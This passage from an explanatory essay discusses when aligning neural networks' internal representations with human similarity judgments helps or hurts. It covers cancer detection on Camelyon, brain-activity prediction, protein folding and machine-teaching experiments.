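Human judgments can be a poor standard because aligning a network with them can weaken distinctions that the task needs but people don't notice. Sundaram and colleagues tested their aligned networks on detecting cancer in Camelyon, a collection of tissue images. Alignment lowered accuracy in four of six networks, by 0.9 to 2.2 points, and raised it by less than a point in the other two. Yet when they used aligned networks to select similar images as examples for a vision-language model, the model classified better, even on medical images.

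Brain scans provide another answer that doesn't depend on opinion. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) took networks that predict a person's brain activity from an image and trained them on similarity judgments. Afterward, the networks generally agreed better with people but predicted brain activity less accurately, slightly for some participants and more for others. The paper describes the gains as much larger than the losses, but better similarity judgments don't help a researcher who only needs to predict brain activity.

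Many practical tasks combine both kinds of question. A radiologist reading a scan may need to decide whether a shadow is a tumor, which doesn't depend on human judgment and which a biopsy may settle. The radiologist may also need to decide whether to report a tiny harmless cyst, and that depends on what doctors and patients want to know. A network could learn to identify tumors from biopsy results and learn what to report from people.

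### Tasks beyond human competence

Nobody can reliably tell how a protein folds by looking at its chain of amino acids. When people can only guess, a network that does better than chance loses accuracy by copying them. Sucholutsky and Griffiths make an exception for such tasks, including drug design, where they say networks should align with the underlying physical or mathematical laws instead of human judgment.

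They also imagine a 16th-century alchemist watching a modern chemist's experiment. The alchemist learns little, because the two represent substances so differently. Teaching the chemist to think like an alchemist would make communication easier but ruin the chemistry.

But people still have to understand and act on what such a network finds, and human-like representations can help them. *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* (2024) reports experiments in which 480 people learned categories from machine teachers. An error-free teacher that scored 0.3 for agreement with the student's representation was about as effective as one that scored 0.8 but was wrong 40% of the time (higher scores mean closer agreement).

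This supports making a system's explanations human-like, but not its answers. Designers could train one part of a system on experimental results and another to present the first part's findings in terms people easily understand. They would still have to check the explanations against the findings, because ease of learning is a poor sign of accuracy. Students who compared those two teachers only by how much they had learned couldn't have told which one was wrong 40% of the time.
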